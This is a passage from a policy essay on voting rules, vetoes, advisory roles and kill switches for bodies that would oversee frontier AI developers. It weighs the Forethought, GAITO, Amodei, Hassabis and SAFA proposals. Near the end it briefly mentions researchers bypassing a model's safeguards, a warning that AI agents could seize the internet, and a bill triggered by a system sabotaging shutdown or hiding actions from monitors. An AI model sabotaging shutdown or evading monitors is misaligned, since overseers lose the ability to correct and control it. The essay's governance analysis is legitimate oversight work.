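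This argument works best for countries that could do well on their own. A country with no frontier developers might join without a veto just to get access to the models. The argument also works less well for companies, because a government can require a company by law to submit to oversight, but nobody can require that of the government of China.

Another argument is that members are more likely to keep rules they have all accepted. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2003) models an organisation that can't force its members to follow a vote. A joint action is worth 1 to each member, but only if all of them take part. In the paper's two-member example, taking part costs 0.5 for a member who favours the action and 1.2 for one who opposes it. If the two disagree and both take part, the supporter gains 0.5 and the opponent loses 0.2, a joint gain of 0.3.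 Before they know which side they will be on, both would therefore prefer a rule under which one yes vote is enough. But the member who turns out to be the opponent can avoid the loss by refusing to take part, which leaves neither member with any gain.

Whether the opponent refuses depends on how much it cares about later decisions. Suppose each member is equally likely to favour or oppose any action, independently of the other. The one-vote rule is then worth an average of 0.2 per decision to each member, and unanimity is worth 0.125. When a refusal ends cooperation for good, the opponent will comply only if it gives each decision at least half the weight of the one before. If it gives later decisions less weight, the members can't sustain the one-vote rule, and unanimity is the best they can do.

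Maggi and Morelli find a similar cut-off in the general model. The weight a member gives to later decisions depends on how patient it is, how likely it is to remain a member, and how often the organisation makes decisions. When that weight is moderate, the best arrangement is unanimity on high-stakes issues and majority voting on low-stakes ones. A government that expects superintelligence within a few years, and thinks the winner will no longer need partners, would give later decisions very little weight and so would be a poor candidate for majority rule.

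The same model gives little support to a developer's veto. Some form of majority rule is almost always best when someone can enforce the result of a vote, and governments can usually enforce decisions against companies in their territory. In the model, one refusal also ruins the joint action for everyone. This assumption fits a ban on training superintelligence, but it fits a shared testing standard less well, because the standard is still useful if one country ignores it.

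Vetoes can also protect members from a majority that uses oversight against a rival. In the nine-member body described earlier, three governments and two developers together have five votes, enough under simple majority rule to stop the third developer's release. The two developers might vote to stop it because the model is dangerous or because it is better than theirs. A veto would let the third developer block an unfair order, but it could block any fair order too. Equal standards for all developers and an appeal to an independent court would provide much of the same protection while still letting the body stop a dangerous release.

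Governments have fewer substitutes for a veto because they may not accept any court's authority over their security. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) predicts that countries in a coalition will demand checks and balances because each will fear that the others could disempower it. The paper's proposed design gives one country most of the votes but is intended to give the others enough ways to stop that country.

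### Forethought's design for an international AGI project

The project would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Forethought defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. Forethought models the project on Intelsat, which set up the first global satellite communications network. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project without its approval.

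Votes depend on equity. The United States gets 52%, and the other eight founders share 15%. Another 10% goes to countries "in good standing", Forethought's term for countries that agree to stop training frontier models. Other countries, companies and individuals can buy the remaining 23% in stages, but only countries get votes.

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can pass them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These major decisions include choosing the company to build AGI, limiting the values the AI can have, and deploying a model. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that giving other countries real influence over only a few decisions makes the plan more feasible and less likely to be slowed by bureaucracy.

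The United States can also block any major decision, because the other holders never have two-thirds of the votes. Under the founder test, no other founder can block one alone, but any four can together, so the United States needs the support of at least five other founders to pass a major decision.

It is less clear whether the two-thirds vote adds anything to the founder test. The proposal doesn't specify whether shares without votes count towards the total. It is also somewhat unclear whether countries in good standing can vote, because the proposal lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and these countries don't need to be members.

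| Shares counted in the total | Total | Two-thirds of the total | Extra votes the United States needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders only | 67 | 44.7 | None |
| Founders and countries in good standing | 77 | 51.3 | None |
| Founders and other member countries, if countries buy the whole 23% | 90 | 60 | 8 |
| All shares, with or without votes | 100 | 66.7 | 14.7 |

If companies and individuals buy the whole 23% and their shares don't count, at most 77 points remain. The United States has 52 of them, or 67.5%, which is just over two-thirds. It would pass the vote test alone, and only the founder test would restrain it. The United States would need other members' votes to pass the vote test only if more than 78 points counted.

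Counting every share, on the other hand, could give each founder a veto if only the founders can vote. They have 67 votes between them, and a major decision needs two-thirds of all shares, or 66.7. Suppose the eight smaller founders split their 15% equally, with slightly under 1.9 votes each. If one of them votes no, the other founders have about 65 votes and the proposal fails, so New Zealand would have the same veto as the United States.

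This ambiguity is more serious in the draft treaty in Forethought's appendix, which requires a two-thirds vote for major decisions but omits the founder test. With a total of 67 or 77, the United States could deploy a model, release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or amend the treaty without anyone else's agreement. Forethought presumably didn't intend this, since it says the rules for major decisions meaningfully constrain US power, and it describes the note as work in progress. A treaty based on the draft should include the founder test and state which shares count.

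### Equity without votes, and kill switches

Under Forethought's proposal, companies can own part of the project but can't vote or sit on its board. Selling them equity is meant to raise more money and make the plan more acceptable to the private sector, while keeping them off the board is meant to make the project more legitimate and more acceptable to governments. Denying companies votes also avoids a conflict of interest that Forethought does not discuss. The project hires one or more companies to develop AGI, and a company with votes could vote for its own contract.

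This arrangement offers members money instead of a veto. Maggi and Morelli find that payments between members make majority rule easier to sustain, because the majority can compensate those who lose a vote. The equity for countries in good standing works similarly, since they share the profits as long as they don't train frontier models without permission. Even with payments, however, unanimity is still the best rule members will keep in the model if they care little enough about later decisions. A government that expects to lose control of its future may also not accept a share of the profits as compensation.

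Forethought adds physical controls to the voting rules. The project would place half its computing power in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. The data centres would have kill switches that the leaders of every founding member could use. These are a safeguard in case the United States seizes the data centres after creating AGI. If each leader can use the switches alone, any founder can stop the project, whatever the result of a vote. A kill switch is in some ways stronger than a veto because it can stop models members approved years ago, whereas a veto only blocks a proposal.

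Giving nine governments these switches is also dangerous, because one leader could shut the project down by mistake, or threaten to do so to get something unrelated. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, which includes the notes to the same proposal, concedes that the United States might not accept the switches. It suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. A founder could then withdraw its own contribution but could not stop a project that had enough chips elsewhere.

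The founders would also divide the key to the model weights. Forethought suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, a method of splitting a secret into pieces so that rebuilding it takes at least a chosen number of them. With one piece for each founder and a threshold of six, any four founders could keep the weights locked. The United States could not unlock them alone, even if it ignored the treaty. But six other founders could unlock them without the United States, even though the voting rules give it a veto over releasing the weights. The United States would probably ask for a version that always requires its piece.

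### Government vetoes over basic standards

In *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, Bayer (2025) proposes a Global AI Treaty Organisation (GAITO) with governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups as members. Its founding agreement would cover only the prevention of global catastrophes caused by AI, in order to attract countries that disagree about human rights or the market. Governments would have "veto power in defining the basic ethical standards". GAITO's independent working groups would write the technical standards that put those ethical standards into practice.

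The proposal doesn't specify whether each government would have its own veto or all of them would share one. If each had its own, a single country could block a basic standard that every other country wanted. If standards instead needed majority approval in a chamber of governments, the chamber could block a text written by companies, but no single government could block the rest. Bayer's aim of consensus among rival powers suggests individual vetoes, though a chamber would be enough to keep companies from writing the standards alone.

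Companies would be members because they control the computing power, data and infrastructure, and already have great influence over governments. Bayer wants their lobbying of governments to take place in the open. Companies might also agree on standards faster than governments that are hostile to each other, as engineers do at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), because common standards help companies sell in more markets. None of these reasons for membership requires giving companies a veto.

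GAITO would enforce its standards through application programming interfaces (APIs), the connections through which other software uses an AI model. Providers of the most capable models would register their APIs and sign a contract to follow the standards. Providers that broke the contract could lose their access keys. However, Bayer would leave enforcement to the member states. This gives a government something like a second veto, because it could accept the standard and then do nothing when its own leading developer broke the contract.

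Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* (2026) revises the plan and partly closes this gap. States keep a veto over foundational standards but lose any veto over technical enforcement. Companies help regulate APIs but cannot define the risk categories alone. The organisation can remove an offender from its register or revoke its keys without waiting for a government to act.

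This is a sensible place to put the veto because it lets governments refuse a commitment without letting them block its enforcement whenever it becomes inconvenient. The plan still depends on the API being the only way to use a model, and Bayer acknowledges that developers could use unregistered APIs or run models inside closed systems. A government that never agreed to the standard would have little reason to help find these developers.

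### A binding veto at set decision points

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, want review committees to have binding power to stop the military use of AI research. They argue that ethics statements and impact assessments produce many warnings but give nobody the authority to act on them. Institutions that show restraint lose money to competitors that don't, and completing an ethics form can become a substitute for changing the decision.

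A committee could use its power when a university licenses technology, accepts military funding or forms a partnership with a defence company. It would need evidence of a risk defined in advance, such as use in autonomous weapons without meaningful human control or in surveillance of ethnic minorities. Communities exposed to these systems would have full votes on the committee. The paper limits the power to the transfer and use of research, but some of its examples also require review before publication, which would make the power much broader.

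Its sample university committee has three researchers, two ethics or policy experts, two community representatives and a lawyer. The committee has 30 days to decide. A veto needs five of the eight votes, so no member can veto anything alone. If four members decline to veto a transfer, it presumably goes ahead. The researchers can appeal, and the committee reviews every veto each year.

A small mathematical model in the appendix only weakly supports the argument for binding power. It measures restraint from 0 to 1 and gives each institution a payoff for showing it when competitors may be less careful. With the paper's default numbers, institutions settle at a restraint of 0.15. Adding a veto sets restraint at whatever level the committee enforces. The model illustrates why voluntary restraint can fail, but it assumes that the veto works.

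Sahoo and colleagues cite nuclear controls, research ethics boards and export controls as evidence that such powers work in practice. Their nuclear example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors can refuse to certify that a country is complying with its commitments. The number of nuclear-armed states has risen only from five to nine since the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, though some had predicted 20 to 30 or more by the 1980s. Sahoo and colleagues credit this limited spread partly to mandatory inspections and automatic consequences.

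Violations don't automatically bring consequences, though. The IAEA can refer a violation to the Security Council, but a permanent member can veto sanctions there, and the paper acknowledges that states with vetoes can shield themselves and their allies. A state can also leave the treaty, as North Korea did in 2003. The nuclear record is decent evidence for inspections, but on vetoes it mostly shows that a member can use one to stop an inspector's findings from leading to sanctions.

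Research ethics boards are a closer match. US institutions that receive federal research money must have a board approve studies on human subjects before they begin, and the board can halt a study later. Scientists can't overrule the board. But a study needs approval to start, whereas a transfer goes ahead unless a majority of the sample AI committee votes to stop it.

The boards also protect only the people who take part in a study. They have no authority over harm to outsiders or over later uses of the findings, which are the main concerns with frontier AI. According to the paper, research abuses have become rarer since the boards began, but laws and professional attitudes changed too, so it's hard to know how much of the decline is due to the boards.

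Export controls have the most force behind them. A company that sends controlled technology abroad without a licence can face civil fines of up to $300,000 per violation, and wilful offenders up to 20 years in prison. But the government holds this power, not a mixed committee. The US commerce secretary used export controls against Anthropic in June without a committee vote, a published criterion or a clear route of appeal. *Dial E* recommends all three safeguards, so the episode supports both its warnings about abuse and its claim that a binding power can stop a company.

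All three comparisons concern an overseer's power over those it oversees, so none supports letting a developer block the overseer. They also apply less well to companies than to universities. A funder can make a grant conditional on a review committee, but a frontier developer with its own money and models can do without the grant. Stopping it from releasing a model would take a law, or a contract it could not easily refuse.

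### The objection that the most risk-tolerant member sets the level of safety

Suppose three governments share a body that decides by unanimity. One would accept a 1% chance that a model enables a serious attack, another 3%, and the last 10%. If models can go on sale unless all three vote to stop them, the body stops only models with a risk above 10%.

Supporters can reply that release should need approval instead. The same three governments would then clear only models with a risk of 1% or less. The draft superintelligence treaty applies this idea to training. It bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic steps (floating-point operations, or FLOP). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from inspectors representing the United States and China, and either side can refuse. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly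 suggests that giving a veto to everyone who approves the rules on AI chips could be desirable, because development would then need the consent of all major stakeholders.

The drawback of a veto is that the most cautious member sets the level of safety, and a member may refuse for reasons other than caution. China could withhold approval from an American training run to help its own companies catch up, and the United States could do the same to China. People who want AI development to stop may accept this, but those who want safe models on the market have more reason to object.

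Requiring approval also doesn't help when the limits themselves need tightening. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the head of the treaty's technical body can change a training limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either the United States or China can veto that approval. The more risk-tolerant government can therefore restore the looser limit by vetoing the change.

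The same paper cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could after two years produce a model that would originally have needed nine times as much computation. The treaty restricts research into better training methods partly to slow this down, but if some of that research continues anyway, a single veto could preserve a limit that is no longer effective.

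Another reply, from Bayer's revised plan, is to treat the common standard as a minimum. The European Union or a group of Asian countries could adopt stricter rules, and a risk-tolerant government could not veto them. Stricter local rules can protect users from a faulty product, but they offer much less protection against someone in another country using a model to attack a European power grid.

Supporters can also argue that a weak standard covering everyone may prevent more harm than a strict one that a major country ignores. Suppose a government that oversees the developers of half the world's frontier models wants a veto. With the veto, it would agree only to a standard that catches 60% of dangerous models. Without it, the other members would adopt a standard that catches 90%, but if the government left, that standard would cover only half the models and catch 45% of the dangerous ones.

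If the government would certainly leave without a veto, the veto is worth giving. If the chance of that is only one in three, refusing the veto catches 75% on average, compared with 60% if the veto is given. In this example, the veto is worth giving only if the chance of leaving is above two-thirds. The decision also depends on what the other members can do to discourage the government from leaving. Forethought suggests, for example, that countries essential to making advanced chips could threaten not to supply the United States if it refused to join an international project.

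Even in hindsight, historians can't easily settle whether a government would have left if denied a veto. Forethought's *Research note on the UN Charter* tentatively finds that the permanent members' veto was "likely close to inevitable". *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (2024) takes the opposite view in its title and notes how much negotiators debated the veto's existence and scope. The founders of an AI body would have to judge the threat in advance, and a government that wants a veto has an incentive to exaggerate its willingness to leave.

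## The case for consultation, with the decision left to others

Supporters of a consultative role, in which members speak but don't vote, think an oversight body needs those members' knowledge more than their consent. They mostly intend the role for developers, although under one 2026 plan the companies would decide and governments would at most advise.

### Why developers might speak but not vote

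A developer that votes on its own model has a conflict of interest, because it loses sales if the vote goes against it. Even an honest company can convince itself that its safeguards are good enough. A charter could bar developers from voting on their own models, but they would still vote on their competitors' models. A developer might be too harsh on a competitor's model because it gains customers if the model stays off the market, or too lenient because the same standard will apply to its own next model. Giving developers no votes at all prevents them from casting votes for either reason.

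Companies can still use money to influence decisions on which they have no vote. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a critique by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), compares AI companies that fund their own evaluators with bond issuers that pay the agencies rating their bonds. The bond-rating arrangement undermined public trust during the 2008 financial crisis. The issuers had no vote on their ratings, but they could take their business to another agency.

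Supporters also want someone to answer for the decision. If an agency head clears a model that then causes a disaster, legislators know whom to question and courts know whose reasons to review, whereas nine members who cleared it in a secret vote could each blame the others. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* takes a similar view of who should have the last word, saying that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules and that no single lab, company or interest group should decide the pace of AI development.

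Developers would still supply their expertise as advisers, and removing their votes can make a stop order much more likely to pass. In the earlier example of a nine-member body, a stop order that all three developers oppose passes 53% of the time if it needs six of nine votes. If the developers only advise, and the order needs the same two-thirds share of the remaining votes (four of six), it passes 98% of the time.

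But advice can change votes. If the developers' arguments lower each member's chance of voting for the order from 0.9 to 0.7, it passes only 74% of the time. That is an improvement if the arguments are sound, but if they are misleading, the developers have gained part of what a veto would have given them.

By July 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind broadly agreed that outsiders should test frontier models before release and that some body should be able to limit access to the most dangerous ones, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). They differed mainly on who should decide.

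### A public agency decides and developers advise

In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to regulate frontier AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a threshold of computing power. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three dangers. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.

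Amodei would limit the blocking power to those four dangers and wants safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The commerce secretary's order against two Anthropic models that month shows why a developer would want such safeguards. Amodei doesn't propose a seat or a vote for developers, or describe a formal right to be heard, though an agency could hardly judge a model without its developer's help.

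Amodei's essay is less clear about what would happen if the government failed to decide. An airline can't fly passengers in a new type of airliner until the FAA has certified it, so delay keeps the aircraft on the ground. Under a power to block, a model is released unless someone uses the power, so delay lets the release go ahead. Amodei's comparison suggests that a model would have to wait for a decision, but his list of powers suggests that it wouldn't. The essay also doesn't specify which official would decide, how large a risk would count as unacceptable, or where a developer could appeal.

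The default when an agency misses its deadline would matter most if the agency were short of staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises a framework in which CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, must evaluate a model before release but cannot block it, and the developer may go ahead if CAISI misses a deadline. Such a requirement is effective only if CAISI can evaluate every frontier model on time. Anyone able to cut CAISI's budget could therefore weaken the requirement without changing the law. An agency with the power to block releases would have the same problem if a missed deadline counted as approval.

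In September, Amodei turned from the release of models to the pace of development. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposes three steps. First, evaluators such as the research organisation METR would work inside each frontier company with the same access as an ordinary employee. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

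*AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes one form an agreement among the companies could take. For example, if a model could exploit software vulnerabilities on its own at a certain success rate, its developer would have to obtain specified safety certifications before developing it further. Someone would have to judge whether a model had reached that point, but Amodei's summary of the plan doesn't assign this task or include a voting rule.

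Amodei gives the government two possible roles. It could help the companies reach a lawful agreement by mediating between them or waiving antitrust restrictions. It could also impose limits itself. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, he calls this the most effective method because regulation also covers companies unwilling to cooperate. If the government only permits an agreement, the companies decide, and any of them can refuse to slow down. Under regulation, they have at most an advisory role.

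By the end of November Amodei had moved further towards regulation. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI systems can be used to improve AI. Companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, adds that the government could block training as well as releases. The June proposal had left a gap here, because a developer that can't release a model can still use it in-house to build a better one.

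More than one government might be able to object. thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei's view that federal law should mostly set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. A developer that wanted to sell in every state would then have to satisfy the strictest one.

Until Congress passes such a law, developers can still obstruct oversight by controlling what evaluators see. thezvi writes that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them full employee-like access, because they also want to protect their intellectual property. Elham Tabassi, who co-wrote the CFR critique, says in the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that auditing remains voluntary and under company control until the companies settle and publish their commitments. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting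 firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. This is close to the arrangement that damaged the credit-rating agencies.

### Independent experts hold the majority

In July, while he still ran Google's AI efforts, Demis Hassabis proposed giving the decision to a standards body instead of an agency. He modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that polices US brokers under federal oversight. Hassabis stepped down in August and now chairs Google DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

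Under the plan in Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, the body would write the assessments, run those relevant to national security with federal agencies and the US national laboratories, and update them perhaps every quarter. Developers would help design the tests at first. Later the body would create its own and keep them from developers, so that nobody could tune a model to pass them. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need highly paid experts and a lot of computing power.

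The plan gives much less detail on how the board would decide. Hassabis's own text mentions only independent technical experts and open-source representatives. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that independents would hold a majority and also lists industry and government members. Neither source gives the number of seats, the voting threshold or how the independents would be chosen.

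Independent members with a majority of seats are sure to control the board only if it can decide by simple majority. A board of nine might have five independents, two industry members, one government member and one open-source representative. In the table below, the industry members always oppose stopping a release, and each of the other seven members favours stopping it with probability 0.9, independently of the rest.

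| Votes needed to stop a release | Votes the five independents need from others | Can the other four members block? | Chance of stopping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | No | 97% |
| 6 | 1 | Yes, if all four agree | 85% |
| 7 | 2 | Yes, any three of them | 48% |

With a threshold of seven, the two industry members need only one ally to protect a release. A founder who wanted to reassure the companies could therefore raise the threshold while keeping the independent majority.

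Who chooses the independent members may matter even more. A new president could change the majority if the government appoints them, and they may not be very independent if the companies nominate them. On FINRA's board, public governors outnumber industry representatives, but Nguyen and colleagues note continuing concern about "composition drift", in which changing conflicts of interest among the public members shift the board's priorities.

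During the voluntary stage, a developer that expected a bad result could withhold its model, share it too late for a proper test, or release it anyway. According to TechCentral, Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, has noted that comparable international bodies, such as the Basel committee on banking, worked because members that ignored them faced real penalties. Hassabis expects the prestige of being a "Frontier Lab" to attract developers. After the events of June, a predictable procedure probably appealed to them more, but under his plan the government could still impose export controls outside that procedure.

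Hassabis would make the tests compulsory for the US market once the assessments had proved "effective and robust", but he doesn't say who would judge that. If the decision needed the developers' agreement, they could keep the tests voluntary indefinitely. He also doesn't say who would decide whether a slowdown was necessary. Even compulsory tests would have limited effect abroad. The body could keep a Chinese model off the US market, but nobody could recall it once its developer had published the weights.

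Nguyen and colleagues think a body of this kind could work, but they see problems besides its independence. It would be a prime target for spies because it would hold unreleased models from every leading developer. Allied governments might not accept standards from an American organisation funded by industry. Developers currently decide release by release what evaluators may see, usually under non-disclosure agreements. The science of testing is unsettled, so a certificate may be out of date soon after the body issues it.

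They recommend that people paid entirely with non-industry money define what counts as safe, that companies pay for shared testing tools, and that public-interest institutions evaluate the models. Each company would commit money and access together for several years, including access to models it uses only internally, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. They also recommend reserving seats for allied governments and public-interest groups.

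These remedies deal with money and access much more thoroughly than with votes. Nguyen and colleagues don't propose a threshold or specify whether the reserved seats would carry a vote. Dividing the work also makes delay more likely, because a late standard or a broken testing tool would hold up the evaluation, and under a voluntary system the developer could release its model in the meantime. The neutral money would also need a source, and Congress could withdraw any funding it provided.

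### Developers decide and governments stay outside

The federal version of this idea has stalled. In July the White House was reviewing a FINRA-based proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), citing The Information, reports that a draft executive order then failed to win enough support within the administration. The three companies now plan to set up their own body without government oversight.

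The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had discussed a standards body before Amodei published his September essay. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that work was under way, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors.

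The companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), they approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House AI adviser, about becoming its chief executive, and also contacted Arati Prabhakar, a former director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. They had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself. By early December they had apparently not announced a launch, a board, a voting rule or any enforcement powers.

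Meanwhile, the US government was pressing companies to improve their own controls. On 3 December, officials met the six companies that had signed the September accord. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December and adopt minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement quoted in the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). SAFA could certify those auditors, but each company could also meet its commitments without a common body.

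If the three founders have one vote each, a simple majority and a two-thirds majority both require two votes. Any two could then outvote the third. Google and OpenAI, for example, could adopt a test that Anthropic's next model would fail. But no law would make the outvoted company stay. If it could leave without losing much, the other two would need its agreement for any burdensome rule, whatever the charter said, so the least cautious company would set the standard.

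Supporters can reply that a body run by developers could start work quickly and would understand the models. ETV Bharat reports that industry insiders doubt CAISI has the expertise or the money to examine the most complex systems. Eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, Congress had passed no new law. Large customers might also insist on SAFA certification, which would make leaving more expensive.

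The conflict of interest is greatest under this arrangement, however, because the companies would write the standards, pay for the body and decide whether to obey it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

thezvi notes that even Amodei, whose company would be a founder, wrote in November that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

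Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects a common body altogether. According to ETV Bharat, Meta argues that no single private or public entity should govern AI and that each company should take responsibility for the safety of its own products. Under this approach, a company can't blame a committee for its decisions, and rivals can't use a joint standard to protect themselves from newcomers. Meta's position is also consistent with the September accord it signed, which leaves each company in charge of its own models. But it does nothing about the conflict of interest, and people whom a model might harm get no say before its release. Without Meta, SAFA's standards would also not cover one of the largest US developers.

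### Antitrust law and agreements among competitors

Governments would have no seat on SAFA, but they could stop some of its decisions in court. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, including price fixing and bare restrictions on output, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits for competition against the harms.

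Holland & Knight warns that an agreement to slow AI development could count as a restriction on output, in which case a safety motive would probably not be a defense. A court would view joint investment in safety research very differently if each company still set its own timetable. Writing test standards would therefore carry much less legal risk for SAFA than coordinating a slowdown.

Uncertainty about the law can also discourage cooperation that a court would allow. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) makes this argument about joint safety testing, shared incident reports and pooled computing power, and proposes legal safe harbours for them. An article in Lawfare suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could help without new legislation by reinstating and updating their guidance, so that companies know good-faith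 safety research falls under the rule of reason.

Amodei's request for a waiver goes further, and lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies have resisted it, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, objects that a small group of commercially aligned companies would write the rules for everyone. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that Anthropic gains an advantage if governments force its competitors to accept costs it has already taken on. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture because large developers can absorb fixed costs that small ones can't.

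A rule can benefit Anthropic and still make the public safer, so the company's motives don't settle whether the rule is a good one. Amodei's computing threshold and Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier would spare many small developers. But safety advocates point out that smaller models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and modify them.

Most of the antitrust specialists who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many would welcome advice from the agencies on particular plans. One argued that the agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to trade off competition against safety. Another thought regulation before release was the real solution. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said his company doesn't need to wait for an exemption before working on safety.

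These difficulties are a reason to let a public body decide. If an agency hears from each developer separately and then orders all of them to slow down, the developers have not agreed among themselves to restrict anything. They would still have to be careful about sharing their plans at joint meetings.

### When the advisers know more than the agency

An agency that depends on developers for its facts may reach the conclusions they want, even if the developers have no vote. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. Nguyen and colleagues note that people who can test frontier models increasingly work for private companies.

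Placing evaluators inside the companies and using tests that developers have never seen would narrow this gap. Nguyen and colleagues also want scholarships in return for public service, stable careers for evaluators, and conflict-of-interest rules to discourage them from using the job as a step towards one at a developer. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so a government team might be able to assess their models faster than a new industry of private assessors could.

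Written reports are probably the weakest remedy. thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that is hard for a determined company to game, and thinks independent audits will help only if a bad audit has consequences. An agency with the power to block a release could impose those consequences if it had enough expertise of its own to recognise a bad report.

### When the decision-maker ignores the advice

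A consultative role disadvantages some members more than others. If an agency ignores a developer, the developer can still challenge the decision in court or, under a voluntary system, refuse to share its next model. The US government could ignore SAFA's standards and use export controls instead. An independent expert can do little except publish a dissent, and a country without frontier developers has even less leverage. TechCentral notes that Hassabis's plan gives African governments no voice in a body that could decide which models reach their markets.

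A charter can make advice harder to ignore by requiring the decision-maker to publish it and answer it in writing before acting. The decision-maker would remain free to disagree, but a court or legislature could check whether it had considered the evidence. Advice that described how to carry out an attack would have to stay secret. In an emergency halt, the decision-maker might have to act first and publish its answer later.

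## The case for powers to act alone when members disagree

An oversight body that decides by vote may decide too late. In June, researchers at Amazon got around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 within three days of its release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects the risk of catastrophe to rise with AI's abilities. A few years ago models could barely write code, and this year Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Amodei warned in September that AI agents acting together might seize the whole internet within a year, perhaps within six months. People who share this fear want someone to have the power to act before the members agree.

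Voting again doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the nine-member body needs unanimity to stop a release and votes once a month. If each member independently favours stopping it with probability 0.9 at each vote, there is still a 23% chance that the body has not stopped the release after three votes. This estimate is optimistic, because a member with a fixed interest in the release would vote against stopping it every month.

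If release is the default when members disagree, a developer doesn't need to win the argument. It can ask for another round of tests, then another, and sell its model in the meantime. If a government member can suspend the model after 14 days of deadlock, the developer has 14 days to offer safeguards that the others will accept, and the government may never have to use its power. This works only if the developer knows about the power beforehand. The order against Anthropic in June could hardly have encouraged an early settlement, because nobody had used export controls in that way before.

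### Who acts when the members cannot agree

The simplest fallback is to let one member act alone. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July, would give such a power to the secretary of homeland security. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the secretary would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, then order a company to slow, suspend or shut down a model. The secretary could act if, for example, a system sabotaged a shutdown instruction, hid its actions from monitors, or caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. The bill concerns a government and the companies it regulates, but a joint body's charter could give the same power to a government member.

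A charter that lets any member act alone, rather than one named member, makes missed dangers less likely but mistaken halts more likely. Suppose any of three governments can halt a model, and their errors are independent. If each has a 30% chance of missing a real danger, all three miss it only about 3% of the time. But if each has a 5% chance of halting a safe model by mistake, at least one does so about 14% of the time.

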